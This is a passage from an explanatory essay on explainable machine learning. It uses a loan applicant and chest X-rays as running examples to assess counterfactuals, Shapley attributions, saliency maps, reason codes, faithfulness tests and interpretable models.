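The first term penalises the distance between the model's output, f(x′), and the target, y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and the applicant's real data. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

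Marta's risk would be 15% with low card use and 10% without the missed payment, so fixing either problem alone would get her the loan. The attributions of 20 and 15 don't show this, and someone who reads both reasons on a notice could easily conclude that she has to fix both.

The answer the search returns depends on how the distance, d, is defined. The paper suggests dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This makes the search favour changes to a few inputs over small changes to many. If card use typically varies by 20 percentage points, going from 88% to 30% counts as 2.9 units. Most people have no missed payments, so the typical variation is zero and the developer has to choose another unit. If removing a missed payment counts as one unit, the answer is that Marta should have paid on time eight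 months ago. If it counts as four, the answer is that she should use less of her card limit, which she can still do.

For this reason, the paper recommends giving people several different counterfactuals. It also warns that the changed case has to be possible as well as close to the original. The same kind of search can find almost invisible changes to an image that make a neural network classify it differently, and nobody would accept those changes as an explanation.

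Counterfactuals offer limited evidence about fairness. If the search has to change an applicant's race to get a different result, the result depended on race. If it changes only income, race may still have mattered, because the search may have found a smaller change that didn't involve race.

### Maps of what mattered in an image

An X-ray has too many pixels for a list of attributions to be readable, so image methods produce a saliency map. The simplest kind uses gradients. For each pixel, the computer calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then marks the pixels where the change is largest.

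Such maps are finely detailed, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for different answers looked nearly identical. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlighted much the same pixels as the map for "dog". A radiologist would learn little from such maps about why a network suspects pneumonia rather than a collapsed lung.

Grad-CAM works with the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many small grids. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The method has four steps:

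1. Calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would change with each cell of each grid.
2. Average these values over each grid k to get its weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each grid, Aᵏ, by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero. The map is max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the map over the original image and colour it.

The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe use grids of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would cover about 2.5 cm, so the map couldn't separate an 8 mm nodule from the tissue around it. Stretching the grid produces smooth colours that look more precise than they are. Setting negative values to zero also hides regions that counted against the diagnosis.

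Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the two images at that pixel. If the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is black in the X-ray gets a score of exactly zero, no matter how much the network relies on it. The method can therefore give little or no weight to the main sign of a collapsed lung, a pocket of air beside the lung, because air looks dark on an X-ray.

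Even a map that highlights the right area shows only where the network found something. A highlighted patch over the upper left lung could mean that the network reacted to the edge of a collapsed lung or to the tube a doctor had already inserted to treat it.

### From attributions to reason codes

Adverse action notices usually state reasons in short standard phrases called reason codes. Before choosing them, a lender has to check whether the model led to the refusal. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed through discussions with banks, gives the example of a lender that approves scores of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and analyses the rest further. If an employee refuses an applicant in that middle band, the Regulation B commentary requires the reasons to come from both the score and the employee's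 assessment. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact, and attributions from the model are irrelevant.

If the model did play a part, the lender usually groups related inputs. Nair and colleagues simulated a credit card applicant with several overdue accounts, using a model with ten inputs. Three inputs measured late payments and accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap between this applicant and an accepted one, while the age of the credit history accounted for 27%. A notice listing the top four inputs would therefore list late payments three times. When Nair and colleagues treated the three late-payment inputs as one, it accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because other factors favoured the applicant.

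Grouping related inputs can change the order of the reasons. Three inputs worth 10 points each would rank below a single input worth 12 if listed separately, but above it if combined. Grouping also hides which field was the problem. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large attribution to card debt as a group doesn't show whether the balance was too high, the limit too low or the ratio between them too high.

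Ranking the reasons then discards how much each one contributed. In another of Nair's examples, a short credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and recent credit enquiries for 36%, but a notice would list both without those figures. It would also omit everything that counted in the applicant's favour, and any sign that two reasons mattered mainly in combination.

The lender also has to decide how many reasons to give. The commentary sets no fixed number, though it states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender that always gives four will leave one out for an applicant with five about equally important reasons, and will add three trivial ones for an applicant refused almost entirely because of late payments. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks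 notices of a fixed length by the average baseline Shapley value of their reasons. It concludes that the rules and purposes of these notices justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

A notice need not say in which direction a factor affected the decision, so its wording can leave this out. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the late payment had a credit history of more than 24 years, and compared with the random group, the length of that history was the second-largest factor against her. By design, the simulation's risk formula scored shorter histories as safer when card use was high. A notice that named "length of credit history" would be accurate, but she would almost certainly think her history was too short.

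Nair and colleagues would prevent some of these surprises by restricting the model itself. They argue that if experts expect risk to rise with the number of missed payments, the lender should use a model that cannot predict the opposite.

### The model's use of an input is not a cause

An attribution of 20 points to Marta's missed payment means that the model's output depends on that entry to that extent, given the baseline. It doesn't mean that the missed payment makes her more likely to default. The payment was someone else's, but the attribution would be the same if it were hers.

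An attribution also doesn't measure how much an input reveals about default. Sudjianto and Burakov calculated both quantities for the refused applicants in their simulation, using log odds, a scale on which many credit models add up risk. Card debt accounted for 0.42 units of the average gap in estimated risk between these applicants and the random group of accepted applicants. But for someone who already knew the rest of the file, learning about the card debt raised the estimated risk by only 0.19 units on average, because late payments and credit enquiries had already revealed much of the same financial stress.

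Counterfactuals have the same limit. The 2017 paper defines them by holding every other input constant, without relying on knowledge of what causes what, but *Rational Shapley Values* notes that advising people what to change requires such knowledge. For instance, paying off a card might empty Marta's savings account, and the model may use her savings as an input too. Or she could borrow the money from her brother, who doesn't report to a credit bureau. Her predicted risk would fall from 40% to 15% and the lender would approve the loan, although she would owe as much as before.

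## Do those reasons match what the model did?

Anyone can check an explanation of Marta's refusal against the four-cell table of risks, but that kind of check isn't possible for a model with hundreds of inputs. A lender that already had the true explanation also wouldn't need a post-hoc one. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each of their tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

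### Testing without an answer key

The most direct test is to change the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. If card use drove Marta's refusal, lowering it in her file should cut her predicted risk by more than changing a randomly chosen input would. This test can wrongly reject a good explanation when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a debt in collection, and an applicant has both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the decision, although each is a fair reason for the refusal.

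A more thorough version of this test deletes the named inputs from the whole dataset and trains the model again. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who use explanations often can't do this because they don't have access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model. Without card use, the new model may learn much the same thing from total card debt and predict just as well, which would wrongly suggest that card use didn't matter to the original model.

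Researchers can also test explanations on data they invent. They might create 100,000 credit files in which only card use and late payments affect default, train a model on them and check whether the explanations name those two inputs. But the model may have learned to use a third input that tracks late payments, and an explanation that correctly names it would be marked wrong. A method that does well on tidy invented files may also fail on real ones.

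Another test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have depended on anything the network learned. An explanation that does change can still be wrong. Finally, researchers compare explanation methods with each other. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but two methods that fill in absent inputs in the same way can make the same mistake.

Another test for medical images is to compare a saliency map with what a radiologist marked, which measures whether the map is plausible. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a set of standard tests for saliency maps, rightly scores plausibility separately from faithfulness, because a faithful map can be implausible. If a network recognises collapsed lungs by the tube a doctor has inserted, a faithful map will highlight the tube and score badly against the radiologist's outline of the lung.

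### Inputs that move together

Credit files are full of overlapping inputs, and these cause trouble for most explanation methods. Take two models that use only two facts, whether someone missed a payment in the past six months and whether they missed one in the past 24 months:

| Missed in past 6 months | Missed in past 24 months | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 15% |
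| Yes | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 40% |

No applicant can fall in the last row, because a payment missed in the past six months was also missed in the past 24. The two models therefore treat every real applicant identically, and no test on real applicants could distinguish them. But calculating Shapley values requires each model's output for that row. For an applicant who answers yes to both questions, compared with someone who answers no to both, Model A's attributions are 12.5 points for the six-month record and 22.5 for the 24-month record, while Model B's are 30 and 5. The main reason changes from the 24-month record to the six-month record only because the models' outputs differ for an impossible applicant.

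Real models have many such rows. The training data contain no examples of them, so the model's output on them is largely an accident of training. LIME's artificial variants have the same problem. In this example, the lender could treat the two records as one input, which would get all 35 points under either model. The lender would then tell the applicant only that missed payments counted against her, which is probably all she needs to know.

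*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are so closely related that equally good models can rank them differently. Suppose a lender trains its model twice on slightly different samples, and the first version relies more on card balance while the second relies more on card use. A faithful ranking must put card balance first for the first version and card use first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both versions, and a complete ranking can't leave the two inputs tied. The core proof takes four lines, and its authors checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

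A lender can still choose which property to give up. Stability seems the natural choice, because Regulation B requires the factors that the model actually scored. Two similar applicants may then get different reasons a month apart because the lender has retrained its model. The lender would avoid that by declaring a tie between factors and naming a broader one, such as card debt.

### Scrambled networks

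Saliency maps became popular partly because they looked convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They took trained image networks, including one that classifies photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output layer. After each step, they redrew the map and compared it with the original.

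Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which adds detail to Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by Guided Backpropagation maps. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, but these maps still outlined the bird in the photograph. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any network.

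In the Integrated Gradients maps, the bird was still visible after several layers had lost their learned weights. But the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer became unrelated to the original almost at once, and someone judging the maps by eye would probably have missed this.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. If a hospital trained a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, and the network's maps still highlighted plausible parts of the body, a radiologist could learn nothing about disease from them.

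*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) limits this result, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. It combines scrambling with a planted rule. Each image contains two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network is trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, plain and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network. So Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned when the relevant object and the distraction are in different places. On an X-ray the two may overlap, as when a tube crosses the collapsed lung, so the result is only modestly reassuring for radiology.

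Researchers still use the scrambling test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that some methods fail it despite doing very well on other measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a network built so that people can read off each image patch's contribution. Randomizing the weights changed the maps a great deal, though less on one of the two similarity measures. This rules out the edge-detector problem for this network, but it doesn't prove that the maps are right.

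### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, all from American technology and financial firms, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most were bothered when the methods named different top factors, ranked them differently or disagreed on whether a factor had helped or hurt. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

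Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. It was worse on German credit files with 20 inputs than on criminal-justice records with seven. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on a word's rank less than 10% of the time. Results varied most on images. LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions when scoring whole objects, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001.

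Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients measures the difference from a baseline. In Krishna's tests on tabular data, methods of the same type usually agreed with each other and disagreed with the other type. But a lender can't justify disagreement this way if it doesn't know which of the two its notice is supposed to report.

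A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer, and the least popular method 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal that a model has learned something absurd. Someone who trusted intuition would have rejected LIME's explanation that a classifier recognised atheists by the word "Posting".

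Fourteen of these people said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to settle them, five had no way to settle them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that percentage represents only 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which includes work from the software company Arthur, proposes training a model both to predict well and to make different explanation methods agree. This may help if it produces a model that is simpler around each case. But when a developer has trained a model to produce that agreement, the agreement is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

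Reasons can also conflict when a lender sticks to one method, as Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation with different comparison groups showed.

### A theorem about guessing

Marta may want to know whether using less of her card limit would lower her risk. She can't reliably infer that from an attribution, even if it shows that card use added 15 points to her risk.

The reasons might not match what the model did. Suppose a model uses only card use, and the baseline is a person who uses 20% of their limit and has a risk of 25%. Marta uses 88% and has a risk of 40%, so card use gets an attribution of 15 points. If she cuts her card use to 80%, her risk falls to 35% in one version of this model and rises to 45% in another. The attribution is 15 points in both versions because it depends only on the risks at 20% and 88% card use, so Marta can't tell from it which version she is dealing with.

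Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general form of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

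SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the applicant, such as rising or falling risk. Let the sensitivity be the share of cases in which they correctly detect the second behaviour, and the specificity the share in which they correctly recognise the first, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

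specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 50% for both and so does exactly as well as this limit allows.

The theorem applies only if the input can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. In the example, the person at 20% meets the baseline condition. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a different behaviour further away, as ordinary neural networks are. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the 800-tree model, but the two versions above could also be made of steps.

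It is also a worst-case result, so SHAP may still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, moved one input at a time up and down by 10% of its range, and compared the result with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because those networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

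Attributions are still correct for a linear model, and a gradient still correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output responds. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how steeply a network's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether it reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. The test would detect more than 90% of networks that react and never flag one that doesn't. To check the effect of Marta's card use, a lender would need perhaps ten runs of her file with different levels of use.

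The theorem also doesn't make the attribution false. Card use accounts for the 15-point difference from the baseline, and a US notice claims no more than that, since it needn't state a direction. The attribution doesn't provide the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so a lender should get that by rerunning the model. Nor does an attribution near zero show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

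### Explanation tools on credit models

The most useful test for lenders comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and two Stanford economists. They used credit-bureau data on about 600,000 Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built two simple models with 44 inputs and two complex models, an ensemble of trees and a neural network, with 652 inputs. The models predicted whether someone would seriously default on any card within two years.

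They then picked 3,000 people whose predicted risk was above 10%, treated them as refused and asked for the four main drivers of each refusal. Five companies that sell explanation tools supplied answers, and the researchers added four versions of free software. Nobody knew the true drivers, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests.

In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the look-alike too. In the second, they moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The averages for the complex models were:

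| How the four inputs were chosen | Look-alikes accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly identified inputs that affected the models' output. Changing those inputs also lowered risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with them. LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models. On the simple scoring formula, however, it beat random choice in both tests, and changing the inputs it identified lowered risk more than changing the ones SHAP identified.

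The results depended heavily on how people used the software. Two of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their attribution, regardless of whether they had raised or lowered the risk. With those tools, the model accepted 15% and 24% of the look-alikes, compared with 6% at most for the other SHAP tools. The rates were higher because a ranking by size can list inputs that lowered the risk as reasons for refusal. If Marta's high income lowered her risk by 25 points and her missed payment raised it by 20, income would come first among the reasons for refusing her. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked inputs this way, so the table probably makes LIME look worse than it is.

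The first test can overrate a tool that names good predictors the model barely used, because someone who resembles a refused applicant on four strong predictors of default is likely to be refused whichever inputs the model relied on. The second test doesn't have this problem, but it creates the kind of implausible files described above, with one measure of late payments improved and the others left unchanged. Together, the two tests make the result for SHAP fairly convincing.

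Good tools still gave different reasons. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four inputs. Blattner and Spiess say that most disagreement among good tools disappears once related inputs count as one, but their own figures seem less encouraging. When they sorted the inputs into 14 groups, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, the overlap rose to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only with four very broad groups based on the type of loan, and a notice that said "credit card" would not help the person who received it.

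The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. On average, they succeeded for 80% of people with the simple scoring formula, using about eight changes each, and for 36% with the tree model, using an average of 62 changes. One tool reached 98% by proposing 235 changes per person. For roughly a third of applicants, the changes had nothing in common with the reasons for the refusal. This fits the theorem, since the things that separate an applicant from others aren't necessarily the things she should change.

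Fairness also needed separate work. Some tools correctly identified inputs that contributed to gaps between racial groups, but dropping a few of those inputs did little to close the gaps and made predictions much worse. Automated searches for a less unequal model did better.

These results carry over only partly to real lenders. The bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, so nobody could turn the drivers into the phrases that applicants read, and the models were less refined than a bank's would be. But a lender could run both tests on its own model in a few days, which would be a reasonable start on the validation that the CFPB called for in its withdrawn footnote.

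### Saliency maps and radiologists

The main comparison for chest X-rays is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung, and the study treated their outlines as the correct answer. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well human experts do. The researchers then tested seven saliency methods on networks that had learned to name the findings without seeing any outlines.

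They scored the maps in two ways. Overlap was the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate was the share of images in which the map's hottest point fell inside the correct outline. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses would not count against the maps.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average it scored 27% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hits. It did worst on small and irregular findings, such as lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM can only highlight large, blurry patches, which suits consolidation because the affected areas also tend to be large and blurry.

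The network identified X-rays containing support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the map's hottest point landed on a device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the image, or the map may have failed to show what it relied on. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't establish which. Either way, a radiologist shouldn't expect the highlighted patch to mark the finding.

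*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye-tracking instead of outlines. On one measure of similarity, radiologists' gaze scored 0.63 against that of their colleagues, and the best version of Grad-CAM scored 0.44. But most of the agreement among radiologists came from looking at the same general part of any chest X-ray. Correcting for this tendency lowered the radiologists' score to 0.03. Gaze is therefore a poor standard for judging saliency maps, because a map could score quite well by highlighting the middle of every image.

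Newer tests are more favourable. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with tumours that radiologists had marked on 912 images, and the hottest point was inside the tumour 91% of the time. The few failures mostly involved faint nodules or nodules under 3 mm. These figures aren't directly comparable with Saporta's, because the network looked for one disease on CT scans, where a tumour stands out more clearly than on an X-ray.

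Clinicians reviewed 100 chest X-ray maps for *PulmoX-Net*, all from correct predictions. They found that 95 at least partly covered the expected area, and that nine showed the network responding to artefacts, which are marks unrelated to the patient's body. If the maps accurately reflect how the network made its predictions, it was sometimes right for reasons that may not hold at another hospital, and its accuracy figures wouldn't have revealed this.

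### Why developers still use them

Defenders of these methods mostly accept the results above but argue that critics expect too much. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals that someone should check and use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

The evidence supports this use quite well. If a developer sees that the maps for pneumonia often highlight a letter in the corner of the X-ray, she can cover the letter on 500 images and count how many predictions change. If 60 change, she has found a serious fault, whether or not the other maps were faithful. She has lost only an afternoon's work if none do. Blattner and Spiess also found that some tools could account for much of the change in a model's predictions when it was used on applicants from a different period, which is what a bank's monitoring team needs to know.

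Explanations are much weaker evidence that a model doesn't use a factor. Even if no map highlights the letter, the network may still be using it, because an input with a low attribution can still affect the output. A firm can even build a model whose explanations hide its use of a forbidden factor, according to research that Krishna and colleagues cite. A supervisor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses ethnicity, or a proxy for it, should therefore ask to run the model on test cases instead of relying on the lender's list of factors.

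A refusal notice is a harder case than debugging because nobody tests the reasons the explanation suggests, and Marta can't run the model herself. The lender could test them by improving the named factors in each refused file, along with the inputs that normally change with them, and rerunning the model. If the predicted risk hardly falls, an employee should review the file before the notice goes out.

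## Would a model simple enough to read solve the problem?

A lender could avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which appeared in a journal in 2019.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that complex models often don't predict better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful inputs such as income or blood pressure, though many developers assume they do. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results and correcting the errors they found in the data.

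Rudin's next premise is that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This is true of simplified copies such as LIME's formulas, but it seems too strong as a claim about all explanations. For example, "You would have got the loan with card use below 30%" can be true of a model made of 800 trees, and the lender can check it by running the model. Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much to be useful, and this applies to more kinds of explanation.

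Rudin also argues that a judge or doctor often knows something that isn't in the data and needs to know whether the model already accounts for it. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. But that is an argument against long questionnaires, since a long scorecard would have the same problem.

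Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require firms to report how well readable models do on the same task. The Financial Stability Institute suggests something similar for banks, which would have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones. Either rule would at least make developers try building a readable model. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the readable models predicted default as well as the others.

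### What a readable model looks like

Software can now design scorecards and rule lists that look handmade. One program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, the rules' error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A related program, RiskSLIM, builds a scorecard with whole-number points and penalises each extra input in the same way.

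An additive model replaces a scorecard's points with curves. For a loan, it might have the form:

log odds of default = β₀ + f₁(card use) + f₂(missed payments) + f₁₂(card use, missed payments)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a graph or coloured grid that a person can inspect. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these graphs and grids from many small decision trees, each using only one input or one pair of inputs.

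The pair term can represent the combination that made Marta's refusal hard to explain. Someone with neither a missed payment nor high card use had a 5% risk. Adding the separate effects of the two on the log-odds scale gives 27%, and the pair term raises that to Marta's actual 40%. Anyone who reads the model can see that the combination matters. The lender still has to choose a baseline and decide how to describe the combination in a notice.

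A lender can also keep its 800 trees but constrain them. During training, the software rejects any split that would make the predicted risk fall as missed payments rise. Nobody can read the finished model, but its predicted risk is guaranteed not to fall when missed payments rise and the other inputs stay the same. But a new missed payment also changes the time since the last missed payment, so the lender has to constrain that input too.

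### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of what a readable model can reveal. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

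The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that lowered it.

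The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

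Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model with 46 inputs and ten pair terms on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. Staff had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

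Reading the model revealed these patterns but not what they meant. The inputs covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not treatment, so someone with no medical knowledge might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Repairing the model also required medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would still wrongly treat asthma as irrelevant, and redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk, which the data can't show because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment.

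Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the asthma patients in the test data had received the same care. The corrected model might score slightly worse on those data. Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), Caruana calls it correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually get.

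### How much accuracy is lost?

Recent comparisons support Rudin's claim about accuracy in some settings but not in others:

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost (tree ensemble) | Best pretrained table model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack, 442,067 people (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Loan default, average of 14 datasets (AUC) | 0.715 | Not tested | 0.750 | 0.764 |
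| 51 datasets from many fields (Elo rating) | 949 | 1,220 | 1,389 | 1,957 |

The heart-attack figures come from a US health survey that Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. The AUCs of all ten models were within 0.005 of each other. The choice of inputs mattered far more, since adding two that usually follow a heart diagnosis, such as a chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. Those inputs are useless for finding undiagnosed patients, much like the blood culture in the sepsis alert.

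In lending, the simplest models lose some accuracy. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that CatBoost ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 75% of the time, compared with 71.5% for logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports a similar gap from an earlier benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles gained three to five points. A good scorecard probably loses less than this, because its developers divide each input into ranges, which lets it represent curves. But a lender can't assume that the loss will be small. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), logistic regression was barely better than chance at identifying companies that would default, while a random forest did well.

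Baesens and colleagues didn't test an EBM, so the best evidence on EBMs comes from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard as of October. The Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another, imply that CatBoost would beat an EBM on about 73% of datasets, though often not by much. On average, the EBM fell 21% short of the best method for each dataset, compared with 17% for CatBoost and 35% for the simple linear model.

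A lender that replaces a tree ensemble with an EBM will probably lose a little accuracy, and one that replaces it with a simple weighted sum may lose a lot. An EBM is not always the best readable model, either. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found no stable ranking, so a developer has to try several. Additive models also do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out.

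### Pretrained models, images and text

The top model on that leaderboard, Kumo-Tabular, fell only 4% short of the best method on average. It belongs to a new class of neural networks that developers pretrain on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. To score Marta, such a network takes in her file and thousands of the lender's past loans, then outputs a probability. The lender never fits a formula, so its validators have no formula to read, and Marta's score can change depending on which past loans the lender supplies.

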